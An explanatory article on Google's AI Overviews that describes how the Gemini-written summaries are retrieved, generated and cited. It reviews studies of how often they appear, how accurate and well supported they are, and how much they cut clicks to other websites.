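# Google's AI Overviews: how they are produced, why they stand at the top of search, and how often they are wrong

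## What is an AI Overview?

An AI Overview is a short text that a language model writes in answer to a search query. Google shows it at or near the top of the results page, with links to web pages as sources. The model belongs to the Gemini family, which is developed by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024 and now offers it in more than 200 countries and territories. Overviews appear automatically for some queries typed into the ordinary search box, so users don't have to request them.

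### The results page from top to bottom

For a query like "why do onions make you cry", the overview is usually the first thing below the search box. It is a few sentences or a bulleted list under the heading "AI Overview", often cut short after the opening lines. Its sources appear as small link markers beside particular statements and as cards with the titles of web pages. Google keeps changing how it displays them. In October, for instance, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about where they lead.

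A longer overview is partly hidden behind a "Show more" button. Tapping it used to reveal the rest of the text. Since January 2026, it has opened AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search, where the reader can finish reading the answer and ask a follow-up question, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026).

Advertisements come next, if there are any. Advertisers pay for these places, and Google labels them as sponsored. They can also appear above the overview or inside it, and a query about onions and tears may well have none. The organic results appear further down. These are the unpaid links that Google's ranking systems select and order for the query. Each shows a title, the name of the site and a line or two of text. Other boxes, such as videos or related questions, may appear between the results.

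Many queries produce no overview, and the page starts with advertisements or organic results. Researchers use the term "trigger rate" for the share of queries in a sample that produce an overview.

An organic result links to text on someone else's site, whereas an AI Overview consists of statements that no one outside Google wrote. An overview can therefore be wrong in ways that a list of links cannot, and understanding how requires a rough idea of how the text is produced.

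### What a language model does, and what retrieval adds

A language model is a program that continues text. During training, it processes an enormous amount of writing and adjusts billions of internal numbers to get better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It does this by assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The capital of Australia is", "Canberra" gets by far the highest probability because the training text contains that fact in thousands of variants. "Sydney" gets a little because people make that mistake in print.

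Suppose the text so far is "The botanist Edith Farrant was born in", and the training text mentioned this (invented) botanist once or never. The model has still learned that a year is likely to follow "was born in", probably one in the nineteenth century for a botanist with that sort of name, so it produces one. The sentence reads as smoothly as the one about Canberra because it follows patterns shared by millions of sentences, but the year may be wrong because the model may not contain that particular fact. Developers give models further training to make them more likely to produce an answer such as "I don't know", which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

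The usual word for such a sentence is hallucination, but studies define it differently. Some use it for any fluent statement that is false, and others for a statement with no basis in the sources the model was given. A false statement copied accurately from a source is a hallucination only under the first definition.

In retrieval-augmented generation, which engineers also call grounding, the system runs a search first, adds passages from the documents it finds to the model's input along with the question, and has the model write its answer from those passages. If the input includes a museum's page about Farrant, the model can take her year of birth from that page and doesn't need to have stored it during training. The answer can also cover events from after the training, and the system can link to the documents it found. For a complicated question, it can run several related searches at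 once and combine the results, a technique Google calls query fan-out.

Overviews work on this principle, with Google's own search systems fetching the pages. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a public explanation of both features, Google argues that overviews generally don't hallucinate in the ways other products built on language models might, because they are designed to show only information that high-quality web results support. Copying a birth year from a page is indeed much easier than recalling it. But the argument holds only if the pages are right and the model reports them faithfully. Google acknowledges in the same document that the system may misinterpret web content or miss its context, and that there may be little reliable material on the web for uncommon or nonsensical searches, a situation known as a data void.

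Owen (2026), in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches*, points out that a human assistant who looked up three things for you would mention that one of the lookups had found little. The generated answer merges all three into one confident block of text, so a weakly sourced sentence can appear next to two well-sourced ones with nothing to distinguish it.

### Featured snippets, fact panels and AI Mode

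Google showed answers above the search links long before it had a language model to write them, and people still confuse these older features with AI Overviews.

A featured snippet quotes a passage from one web page near the top of the results. For a search on how long to boil an egg, it might quote two sentences from a cookery site and link to the page. If the answer is wrong, either the site is wrong or Google picked the wrong passage, such as one about goose eggs. An overview on the same question might combine information from three cookery sites into a sentence that none of them contains. This can introduce a new kind of error, in which the sentence is false even though all the source pages are correct.

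A fact panel also displays existing information instead of composing an answer. Its entries come from the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of people, places and things and the relations between them, so a search for a mountain's height brings up a stored number. Google says the Gemini model behind overviews works together with the Knowledge Graph, so a reader can't always tell whether a figure in an overview came from the database or from a website.

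AI Mode is the hardest feature to distinguish from AI Overviews, partly because Google no longer wants to keep the two separate. It began in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment for paying subscribers, running on a custom version of Gemini 2.0. It gives long answers and carries context from one question to the next, and Google intended it to generate answers for far more queries than AI Overviews did. Google warned at the time that the two would probably show different responses and links for the same query, since AI Mode used more advanced models and newer techniques.

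Since then, Google has been bringing AI Overviews and AI Mode closer together. Google's *Just ask anything*, which announced the January 2026 changes, presents the overview as a quick snapshot and AI Mode as a deeper follow-up conversation. In July, Pichai (2026) described the two as "one seamless Search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and in November, Haynes (2026) concluded in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that both were merging with traditional search into a single product. The difference may soon hardly matter to people searching, but it matters a good deal when interpreting measurements, because an error rate for AI Mode does not apply to the text at the top of the ordinary results page.

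### From experiment to 2.5 billion users

Google presented the forerunner of AI Overviews, the Search Generative Experience, at its I/O developer conference in May 2023. Users had to sign up for it through Search Labs, Google's programme for testing unfinished features. On 14 May 2024, Google announced the US launch under the name AI Overviews, and users no longer had to sign up. Within weeks, overviews had included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, and Google reduced the range of queries that produced them.

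Google scaled back AI Overviews only briefly. In August 2024 it extended them to six more countries, including the United Kingdom, India and Japan, and at the end of October to more than 100. By May 2025 they were available in over 200 countries and territories and more than 40 languages.

The number of users grew as overviews spread to more countries. Google put it at more than a billion in March 2025. The latest figure, which Google gave at its I/O conference on 19 May 2026, is more than 2.5 billion (Fortune, 2026). Two months later, Pichai said that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users, but he gave no new figure for overviews.

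The 2.5 billion figure for AI Overviews measures reach. It includes people who wanted a list of links and got a summary on top of it, whereas each of the Gemini app's 900 million monthly users that May had chosen to open a chatbot. The overview figure is a good measure of how many people the errors can affect, but very weak evidence of how many people like the feature.

Google has changed the model that writes AI Overviews several times. In 2025 it used more than one, according to the technology site Chrome Unboxed, with a router that sent simple questions to faster, lighter models and complex ones to stronger models. Google itself spoke only of a customized Gemini model. *Google Search with Gemini 3* (Reid, 2025) announced the next generation, Gemini 3, for AI Mode on 18 November 2025, and Google made it the default for overviews worldwide at the end of January 2026. AI Mode moved to Gemini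 3.5 Flash in May, the Kenyan site Newstrends reported.

The current stage began on 12 November 2026, when *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced a new model for Search in all countries. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Hydrogen answers every question in AI Mode by default, but only the hardest questions in overviews. The model behind an overview therefore depends on the question again, and Google's wording does not specify which model answers the easier ones.

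Hydrogen is a fast model, but Google has more powerful ones. Google's summary of AI features in Search also lists Gemini 4 Carbon, a "frontier model" for the toughest tasks, without linking it to AI Overviews. Sood (2026) reports in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* that Google promises Hydrogen will better handle long questions, several questions at once and typing errors, and will find relevant pages from a wider range of websites. These changes could well make the answers more accurate too, but Google reported no accuracy figures with the launch, as Owen pointed out.

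Evidence on overviews therefore goes out of date. An error rate measured in early 2026 applies only to the models in use then. It will also be hard to tell what Hydrogen itself has changed, because Google introduced it two days after starting a core update, a broad revision of the ranking systems that also supply overviews with their pages. If overviews are better or worse in December than in October, the cause may be the new model, the new ranking, or both.

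### Accuracy and support

A statement in an overview can be judged for accuracy and for support. Accuracy means that it answers the question correctly, whatever the cited pages contain. Support means that a cited page contains what the statement claims, whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose somebody searches for the year the lighthouse at Skerrow Point, an invented place, was first lit. The overview answers "1871" and links to a page on a local walking club's website. The harbour authority's records confirm the year, but the linked page doesn't support it. That page is about the cliff path and mentions the lighthouse only as a landmark, without saying when it was first lit.

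The year 1871 may have come from the model's training, or from another page that the search fetched, with the link pointing to the wrong page. The reader can't tell which. Readers who click the link find nothing to check the year against, and those who don't may take the link as proof. This does no harm here because the year happens to be right, but a wrong year produced the same way would look the same.

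The opposite case is just as possible. Let the walking club's page give the year after all, but with two digits swapped, as 1817. The overview repeats 1817 and links to the page. Now the support is perfect and the answer is false. Google's main safeguard, that web results should back up whatever an overview contains, has worked as intended, and the reader still leaves with the wrong year. (The two senses of "hallucination" come apart here as well. If the walking club's page was all the model had to go on, 1871 was a hallucination in the sense of having no basis in the sources, and 1817 is one only in the sense of being false.)

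The two properties also call for different tests. To check accuracy, a researcher needs a trustworthy answer from another source, so these tests favour questions with a single short answer, such as a name or a date. To check support, a researcher needs only the overview and the pages it cites. An overview usually contains several statements, some sound and some not, so studies of support often split it into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that can be checked separately. "The lighthouse, first lit in 1871, is 24 metres tall" contains two. Because there can be thousands of claims to check, researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that compares each claim with the cited page, or each answer with the reference answer, but also makes mistakes.

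Two studies of the same overviews can therefore both be correct even if one finds that most of the answers are right and the other finds that many of the citations don't support what the overviews say.

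## How does Google decide when to show one, and how is the text produced?

Google's systems decide whether a query should get an AI Overview, search for pages, pass material from those pages to a Gemini model, and attach links to the text the model writes. Google has described these steps in general terms, but it doesn't publish the thresholds for showing an overview or the searches behind a particular answer. Outsiders have to infer those from the queries they enter and the results they get.

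Google has described the process in several places. After the public explanation of 2025, it introduced a guide for website owners in May (Google, 2026), followed in November by *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) relays the order of the steps from the November document. Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, also discussed the process this spring on Search Off the Record, a podcast made by Google's Search team.

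In the guide, Google uses the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" as an example. The query is convenient to follow through the whole process because it has no single short answer and is neither urgent nor sensitive.

### The rules for showing an overview

Google states two conditions for showing an overview. It should add something beyond what people already get from Search, and Google's systems should have high confidence in the quality of the response. The lawn query meets the first condition because a good answer draws on several kinds of advice, which the searcher would otherwise have to collect from several pages. A summary would not help someone who types "facebook" to log in.

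Google says it has refined its systems to keep overviews off queries about highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. For current events and breaking stories, where the facts can change by the minute, it says only that overviews "may not appear". It has also made changes to limit overviews in data voids, where the web has little reliable material.

Medical and financial questions are not on that list, so Google's stated rules allow an overview for a question about chest pain. Google puts such questions in a category called "Your Money or Your Life" and promises a higher standard for the sources behind the answers, often with advice to consult an expert.

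In an older version of its guide for website owners, Google wrote that overviews "often don't trigger" because they appear only when its systems determine that they add to ordinary Search. Outsiders can measure how often overviews appear.

### How often overviews appear

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran a crawler, a program that operates a web browser automatically. Every 24 hours it collected the queries trending in the United States in 19 topic categories from Google Trends, Google's public record of popular searches. It then typed each query into Google and recorded whether an overview appeared, what it contained and which pages it linked to.

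Every search started in a browser with no cookies or history, so earlier searches could not influence the results. All the searches came from servers in Northern Virginia, and the findings apply only to the American version of Search. The crawler made 55,393 searches and got an overview in 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. Many queries were searched repeatedly because they trended on more than one day or in more than one category. Giving each of the 32,608 distinct queries equal weight raises the rate to 16.0%.

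The average hides very large differences between kinds of query:

| Kind of query | Searches | Trigger rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| All other queries | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Starting with "how" | 535 | 84.3% |
| Starting with "why" | 139 | 73.4% |
| Starting with "who" | 353 | 47.9% |
| Starting with "did" | 211 | 39.8% |
| Two words | 22,941 | 3.4% |
| Four words | 6,829 | 20.0% |
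| Six or more words | 3,608 | 58.1% |

Xu and colleagues counted a query as a question if its first word was one of 15, such as "how", "what" or "is". The lawn query begins with "how" and has nine words, so it belongs to two of the groups with the highest rates. Longer queries had a higher rate even when they were not questions, reaching 38.7% for those of six words or more.

This pattern fits Google's first condition well. Questions that need an explanation get overviews more often than questions that need a name or a yes or no, and both get them far more often than two-keyword searches do.

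The evidence on sensitive topics is harder to interpret. AI Overviews appeared for 7.5% of politics searches and 9.6% of law and government searches. Xu and colleagues read these low rates as a sign of editorial choices that Google hasn't disclosed. But the rates were about as low for travel, at 8.7%, and for climate, a category full of weather forecasts, at 7.4%. Beauty and fashion, where Google has no obvious reason for caution, had the lowest rate of all, 3.5%, though on only 142 searches. The rates by topic also don't account for phrasing, and political queries may contain more bare names and fewer questions. It is still plausible that Google holds back on politics, but these figures can't establish it.

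Health had a rate of 26.6%, nearly twice the average. This would make sense if Google handles risky medical answers mainly by requiring better sources, and only occasionally by withholding the overview.

Google seems less cautious about breaking news in practice than its statements suggest. The whole sample consists of trending queries, and the trigger rate rose on two of the three busiest days. It reached 22.3% on 16 March, the day after the Oscars and the selection for the college basketball tournament, and 32.1% on 2 April, which the researchers link to the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission. The rise doesn't mean that Google favours news, because people may have typed more questions on those days, and science queries had a high rate anyway (39.9% over the whole period). But many overviews do appear on subjects in the news, and the crawler even got them for searches such as "school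 closings for tomorrow".

The study can't test Google's promise about data voids because it uses trending queries. Many people are searching for these topics, and somebody has usually written about them.

### Why other studies report much higher rates

Some other published trigger rates differ greatly from 13.7%. In September 2026, for instance, an audit of health questions by Agnoli and colleagues found a rate of 96.4%. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of queries.

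Questions made up only 7.6% of the searches by Xu and colleagues. Google showed an AI Overview for 64.7% of the questions and 9.5% of the other searches, for an average of 13.7%. If half the searches had been questions, the average would have been about 37% without any change in Google's behaviour.

The health questions also tend to be longer than trending searches, they come from a topic where overviews appear more often than average, and few of them concern events still in progress, such as a football match. All three differences raise the rate. Google may also have extended overviews to more queries between April and September, but the two studies' samples are too different to show how much of the gap comes from that.

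Neither number is the share of all Google searches that produce an overview. Sport alone accounted for 51.4% of the searches by Xu and colleagues, and a list of trending queries leaves out most of the ordinary or odd things people look up. The rate for the relevant kind of query is more useful to an individual searcher than any average. Overviews appear most of the time for someone who usually types full questions, but rarely for someone who types two keywords.

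### A stable decision about an unstable text

Popular queries came up again on later days, so Xu and colleagues could check whether Google treated them the same way each time. They compared 17,867 pairs of searches for the same query on two different dates. In 95.9% of the pairs, an overview appeared both times or neither time. Some of that agreement is expected, since most queries get no overview on any day. But if overviews had appeared at random in 13.7% of searches, only about 76% of the pairs would have agreed, so the decision depends fairly consistently on the query.

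When both searches produced an overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of pairs and the set of linked pages in 0.24%. On average, about 16% of the distinct links across the two overviews appeared in both.

Trending queries are especially likely to have new pages to draw on as the news changes, so the lawn query would probably vary less. Even so, two people who ask the same question on different days should expect to read different texts from different sources. Nobody can reliably check a reported error by repeating the search later, and a screenshot is often the only record of it.

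It is unclear when Google's systems decide whether to show an overview. They could judge the query before searching, the pages after finding them, or the finished text. According to Schwartz's account of the November document, Google checks a response before showing it, so it may well reject some overviews after the model has written them. Xu and colleagues found a possible sign of this in the code of seven results pages, which contained a hidden message that an AI Overview was not available for the search. Google may have prepared a place for an overview and then withheld it, but seven pages are little evidence, and an ordinary technical failure could have left the same message.

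### Query fan-out

Once Google's systems have decided to answer the lawn query, they search for the words as typed. The model may also write related queries, which run at the same time and which the user doesn't see. Google's examples for the lawn are "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn".

Fan-out is meant to find pages that the original query would miss. A gardening site may have a good article on pulling dandelions by hand that never mentions a lawn "full of weeds". The article might rank far down for the original query but near the top for "remove weeds without chemicals", so with fan-out it can still contribute to the answer.

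In March 2025, Google described fan-out only for AI Mode, but it has since confirmed that overviews can use it too. In the podcast transcript published by Search Engine Journal, Todorovic describes an overview as "your normal search with perhaps a few fan outs". He contrasts this with AI Mode, which also relies on Search but has newer infrastructure and a bigger platform of its own, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* (2026).

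The number of extra searches is unknown, apart from Todorovic's "a few" and the November document's "one or more". Google doesn't show these searches on the results page, so an outsider can guess that a page about herbicides came from a query about herbicides but can't confirm it.

### Retrieving pages and facts

The searches run on Google's index, the record of web pages that Google builds by visiting them automatically. Schwartz reports that Google's systems first check that the ranked results for the query are relevant, then send snippets from those pages to the model as a basis for the overview.

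Google is less clear about how much of a page the model receives. Todorovic mentions titles, snippets (normally a line or two of text) and "additional context" from the pages. Google says in its guide that its systems review specific information from the retrieved pages. The model may therefore receive a couple of sentences from one page and several paragraphs from another.

A model that gets only a page's snippet can repeat its advice accurately but leave out an important warning. For example, the snippet might recommend a certain weedkiller in early spring, while text further down the page says not to use it on newly sown grass. Someone who followed the advice without seeing that warning could ruin a new lawn.

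Google can use a page from its index for this step only if the page is eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet and its site is included in generative search features through Search Console, Google's control panel for website owners. The second requirement is recent. When Xu and colleagues ran their crawl, publishers could keep their text out of overviews only with general controls that also affected how they appeared in ordinary results. Pages whose owners had used those controls may be missing from the crawl's citations.

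Some of the material doesn't come from web pages. Some of it can come from the Knowledge Graph, though Google hasn't explained how information from that database gets into a sentence. The Knowledge Graph probably contributes little to an answer about a weedy lawn. Google's records of products and local businesses could be more useful, since Google says its generated answers can include both. The answer might list a weedkiller or a nearby garden centre.

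In overviews on the weather, Xu and colleagues found temperatures and wind speeds that didn't match the cited pages. They suspect that the numbers came from another such source, Google's own weather feeds, and that the pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them. If so, the overviews may have been correct when they appeared, even though the cited pages no longer matched them.

### Is the retrieval the same as ordinary Search?

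Google says that overviews rely on its normal ranking systems. Todorovic says the retrieval and ranking underneath are "the old style, the old school", with the overview as a separate feature on top.

The US government's antitrust case against Google revealed a different retrieval system, called FastSearch. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in his September 2025 opinion on remedies that Google uses it to ground its Gemini models. FastSearch fetches fewer documents than ordinary Search and returns a shortened ranked list, which makes it faster, but its results are of lower quality than the fully ranked ones.

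Google might want something like this for overviews because the lawn query could set off four searches instead of one, and people expect an answer within seconds. Google hasn't confirmed that overviews use FastSearch, though several commentators on search have assumed it. The descriptions from Todorovic and the November document suggest ordinary ranking, at least for the query as typed. Both accounts could be right if ordinary Search handled the original query and FastSearch handled the related ones, but that is only a guess.

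If overviews used FastSearch, the model would sometimes work from lower-quality pages than those in the search results below. One way to look for this difference is to compare the pages an overview cites with the results on the same screen.

### Do overviews rest on the "top web results"?

Google says overviews contain information backed up by "top web results". Xu and colleagues tested this by checking whether the domains cited in each overview, such as wikipedia.org, also appeared among the first-page results for the same query. On average, 29.8% of the cited domains did not.

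Even this figure overstates how closely the overviews' sources match the top search results. The first pages in the study contained about 32 links each on average, many of them to videos and social media posts, so a site had many chances to appear. Only 48.0% of the cited domains were among the first ten links, and 31.5% among the first five. The comparison also counts a match when the overview and the results link to different pages on the same site, such as two different Wikipedia articles.

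So if "top web results" means the highest results for the words somebody typed, the description is wrong for about half of the cited domains. Google may mean something broader, since with fan-out a page can be a top result for "best herbicides for lawns" without appearing anywhere in the results for the original lawn query. PPC Land, an online advertising trade publication, gives the same explanation for why an overview can link to pages beyond the ten classic results below it.

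Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that overviews draw on a separate pool of sources and prioritise them differently from Google's ranking algorithm. Their figures show that the two sets of sources differ, but not why. The same algorithm, applied to four queries instead of one, would also produce sites that are missing from the first page. To distinguish between the two explanations, a researcher would need the related searches and the results for each, and Google publishes neither.

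Cited sites that were missing from the first page of results scored slightly higher on the credibility measure Xu and colleagues used than cited sites that appeared there. But a reader who distrusts the overview and scrolls down to compare will see a partly different set of sites, which may not include the page that supplied the doubtful sentence.

### Writing the text

The model then writes the answer using the question about the lawn and the text retrieved from perhaps a dozen pages. Google has customised the model for this job, presumably with instructions on length, tone and the use of sources, but it hasn't published them.

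For the lawn, the result might be a short introduction followed by advice to mow higher, pull the larger weeds, treat the rest with a herbicide and sow new grass in the bare patches. The model could have taken all four steps from one page or each from a different page. Todorovic says overviews combine "an interesting selection" of the results. He doesn't explain how the model makes that selection, or what it does when one gardener recommends a herbicide and another advises against it.

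In 2025 Google reported using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable output, to train AI Mode to favour statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports. The same document describes no such training for the overview model, though Google may well use it there too, especially now that the two features are merging.

People are involved mainly in testing the system. Before Google changes anything in Search, raters follow published guidelines to compare results from the current and proposed versions. Engineers then take the figures to a launch review, where managers can send a change back if it improves the average but fails badly on some kinds of query. Todorovic confirms that the AI features go through this process. These tests can catch a model that is generally worse than its predecessor, but the model writes each answer after someone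 asks for it, so they can't catch a mistake in a particular answer, such as one about lawns.

### Are the links chosen before or after the text?

The overviews that Xu and colleagues sampled typically had eight links, with a range of one to 32. Google's descriptions don't make clear whether the answer came from the linked pages, though readers tend to assume it did.

According to the November document, the model writes the response using the web results it has found, and "then cites and links to the pages that support the information", a step Google calls corroboration. Taken literally, this means the links are added after the text is written. But the older guide says that Google's models identify more supporting pages while they are generating the response. Google may have changed the process between the two descriptions, or one may be a looser description of the same process.

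A system like this could link its answers to sources in two ways. The model could keep track of its sources as it writes, so that when it takes the advice about mowing from a university's gardening page, it links to that page. Or the model could write the whole answer first, and the system could then look for pages that agree with each sentence. In that case, the advice about mowing might come from the university's page or from the model's training, but the link might go to a lawnmower shop that gives the same advice.

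Either link will do for someone who only wants to know how high to mow, as long as the page contains the advice, but the difference matters when the answer is wrong. In the first kind of system, the link leads to the page where the mistake began or to the page the model misread. In the second, the link may be unrelated to the mistake, and there may be no source page to find because the model produced the claim from its training. The difference also matters to the university, because its work could go into the answer while the shop gets the visitors.

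Google's systems then choose which links to display, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources, so a page that contributed to the answer may not get a visible link. The preference for diversity shows in the links that Xu and colleagues collected. The five most frequently cited sites received 20.0% of the overview links, whereas the five most frequent sites in the first-page results received 47.0% of the links there. After their crawl, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced new ways of showing links in May, and the display changed again in October.

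The order of the steps in the November document makes it more likely that Google makes at least the final choice of links after the text is written. It doesn't show whether the model always received the linked pages before it started writing. The overlap figures don't show this either, because both kinds of system could cite sites from outside the first page. For now, a link in an overview is best treated as a page that Google's systems selected as support for the text, which may or may not be the source of the sentence.

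## Why does it appear above the links to websites?

An AI Overview appears above the links because Google has chosen to put it there. Google's ranking systems order the organic results by comparing the pages that match a query and putting the one they rate highest first. The overview is a separate block, like the advertisements or a row of videos, and isn't ranked against those pages. Google decides where on the page each block goes.

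The overview usually appears at the top, but not always. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded the searches of more than 700 Americans early in 2026. When a search produced an overview, it appeared above every organic result more than 80% of the time and further down otherwise.

It isn't clear how Google's systems choose between these positions, but a British regulation offers a clue. The *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), includes a rule that Google must apply the same objective criteria to its own products as to equivalent products from other companies. The CMA exempted new search features from that rule for up to six months so that Google can test different positions and find the best one by "user utility", roughly how much the feature helps people there.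 Google probably chose the top for overviews through similar comparisons, in which case it also decided what counted as helpful.

A high position therefore means different things for a link and for an overview. The first organic result ranked above other pages on Google's measures of relevance and quality, while the overview met Google's conditions for appearing without being ranked against other answers.

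### Featured snippets set the precedent

According to *Beyond Rankings* (2023), a study of how extra features on the results page affect clicks, Google introduced the first such feature in 2002 and began using them much more in the mid-2010s. Features that answer the question directly, such as the featured snippet, also became more common.

Critics complained then, much as publishers do now, that Google was taking information from other people's pages and displaying it so conveniently that nobody needed to visit those pages. Google advertised that websites gained clicks, visits and reading time when it featured them.

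Both sides could be right about snippets, since the site that Google quotes may gain visitors while the sites below it lose them. It is harder for a website to gain visitors from an overview. The one about the weedy lawn, for example, might give the whole procedure and divide the credit among eight sites, whereas a snippet credits only one.

### The reasons Google gives

In its 2025 public explanation, Google argued that overviews help people get the gist of a complicated subject faster, especially when the question might once have taken several searches. It also reported that people who use overviews search more, are more satisfied with their results, and spend longer on the websites they click on. Google called these clicks "higher quality". In June 2026, its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* repeated the claims about satisfaction and frequent searching, this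 time for generative search features in general. Neither document gives figures for these two claims or explains how Google measured satisfaction.

Most of these are reasons to have a summary somewhere on the page, but only speed is clearly a reason to put it first. If the lawn summary came after ten links, many people would open two or three gardening sites before reaching it, and it would save them no time.

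### The reasons other people suspect

Competition from chatbots is the commercial reason with the most support in Google's own statements. Google opened its June announcement by saying that people are "increasingly turning to generative AI tools" to find and understand information. In its response to the CMA, it objected that some of the proposed rules could restrict it more heavily than "its close AI rivals". It is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that Google puts the overview at the top because of this competition. Someone tempted to ask a chatbot instead is more likely to stay with Google if an answer is the first thing on the page.

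Some people also suspect that Google wants to keep users on its own pages. The overview now leads to AI Mode, where a reader can keep asking questions without visiting another site. That motive is a guess based on the design.

The argument about advertising is also an inference. Google earns money from advertisements on the results page, while many websites earn it from advertisements on their own pages. When an overview answers the question, a website can lose a visitor while Google keeps its advertising space. Xu and colleagues base this argument on what they found on results pages, and had no internal document on why Google chose the layout.

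Researchers can use click data to check whether overviews have the effects that Google and its critics describe, but not to establish Google's motive for placing them above the links.

### What happened when researchers removed the overviews

Comparing clicks on searches with and without an overview can mislead, because Google shows overviews far more often for questions than for other searches, and people may click less after asking a question whether or not they see an overview. Agarwal, of the Indian School of Business, and Sen, of Carnegie Mellon University, avoided this problem by removing overviews for a random group of people.

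They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for all their searches.

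The extension also recorded which pages would have had an overview (about 42%), so Agarwal and Sen could compare searches for which Google supplied an overview, with and without it on the screen. Afterwards, more than 95% of the people in the control and removal groups said they had noticed no change to the page or weren't sure, so they probably weren't adjusting their behaviour to the experiment.

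These two groups made 70,132 searches. The April draft of the paper gives the following averages:

| Measure | Overviews visible | Overviews removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Searches for which Google supplied an overview* | | |
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click to another website | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clicks to other websites, overview at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
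| Clicks to other websites, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| *Searches for which Google supplied none* | | |
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews reduced clicks to other websites by 38% and increased the share of searches without such a click by 33%, from 54 to 72 in every hundred. PPC Land reported that the effects were slightly larger, at 39.8% and 34.5%, after a revision in June 2026. As a check on the method, the last row of the table compares the two groups on pages without an overview. The extension changed nothing on those pages, and the groups clicked about equally often there.

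Almost the whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page. The first organic result lost the most clicks, getting 0.12 per search below a visible overview and 0.23 when the extension had removed it. Agarwal and Sen point out that they didn't vary the position themselves, so position may not explain why overviews at the top reduced clicks more. Google may put overviews lower down for questions where people want to visit a website anyway, and those people would click just as much with an overview at the top. Testing this would require moving the same overview up and down the page.

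### Were people happier with overviews?

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated Google from 1 to 5 on overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The average for each was 4.0 or 4.1, both among people who had overviews and among those who didn't.

The experiment also gave little support to Google's other claims. The number of searches hardly differed between the groups. Clicks from pages with overviews didn't turn out to be "higher quality" either. In a later article on the experiment, Agarwal and Sen add that people who clicked through from those pages spent about as long on the websites as everyone else and were just as likely to leave straight away.

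Google may still have data that support its statements. It referred to people who *use* overviews, and they may be keen searchers who were satisfied to begin with. The experiment is also too small to show whether overviews change how often people search. Participants in the control group made about 98 searches each, and those in the removal group made about five fewer. Given the published margin of error, overviews could have raised the number by as much as 20 or lowered it by about 10. The experiment could easily have missed an increase of ten searches per person, which would presumably matter to Google.

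The satisfaction result is more precise, but the questions were about Google in general. People who never noticed that the overviews were gone could hardly credit them with saving a little time. Satisfaction ratings also don't measure whether people got the right answer, because someone who believes a wrong answer may be happy with it.

A search can also succeed without a click. Someone who wants to know how high to set a mower can read the answer in the overview without visiting a website. Search engineers call this "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test of a ranking model in which clicks rose while the estimated amount of good abandonment fell. The lost clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment are therefore a good measure of what websites lose, but a poor one of what searchers lose.

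The experiment supports only half of the suspicion about keeping people on Google. Fewer people left for other websites, but they didn't click more on Google's own features or search more, and many apparently just stopped. Google introduced the link from the overview to AI Mode in January, while the experiment was running, so the results can't show how well that link keeps people on Google.

The people whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group (counting all searches, with and without overviews). They were also much less satisfied, with average ratings between 2.9 and 3.2. But they had to use AI Mode for every search, presumably even to find a login page, and many dropped out or found a way around it, so their ratings are weak evidence about people who choose AI Mode for a question that suits it.

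### How often people click on the sources

The links inside an overview don't come close to making up for the clicks that the organic results lose. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied the browsing of 900 American adults who had let the Pew Research Center install tracking software on their devices in March 2025. When a results page had an overview, they clicked on a source cited in it in only about 1% of visits.

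Users in the study clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with an overview, compared with 16% of the others. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and phrasing of the query and each person's habits. Because users weren't randomly assigned to see overviews, this doesn't prove that the overviews caused the differences, but the experiment found differences in the same direction.

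The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers collected the results pages in April, some weeks after the searches, and counted clicks on only the first three sources in each overview. Agarwal and Sen later found that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. The 1% is a share of visits rather than clicks, but the two findings are fairly consistent, since one click on a source for every eight on ordinary results would be 11% of clicks. Google has since added more links within the text and previews of the linked pages, and people may now use the links more.

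### What this costs websites

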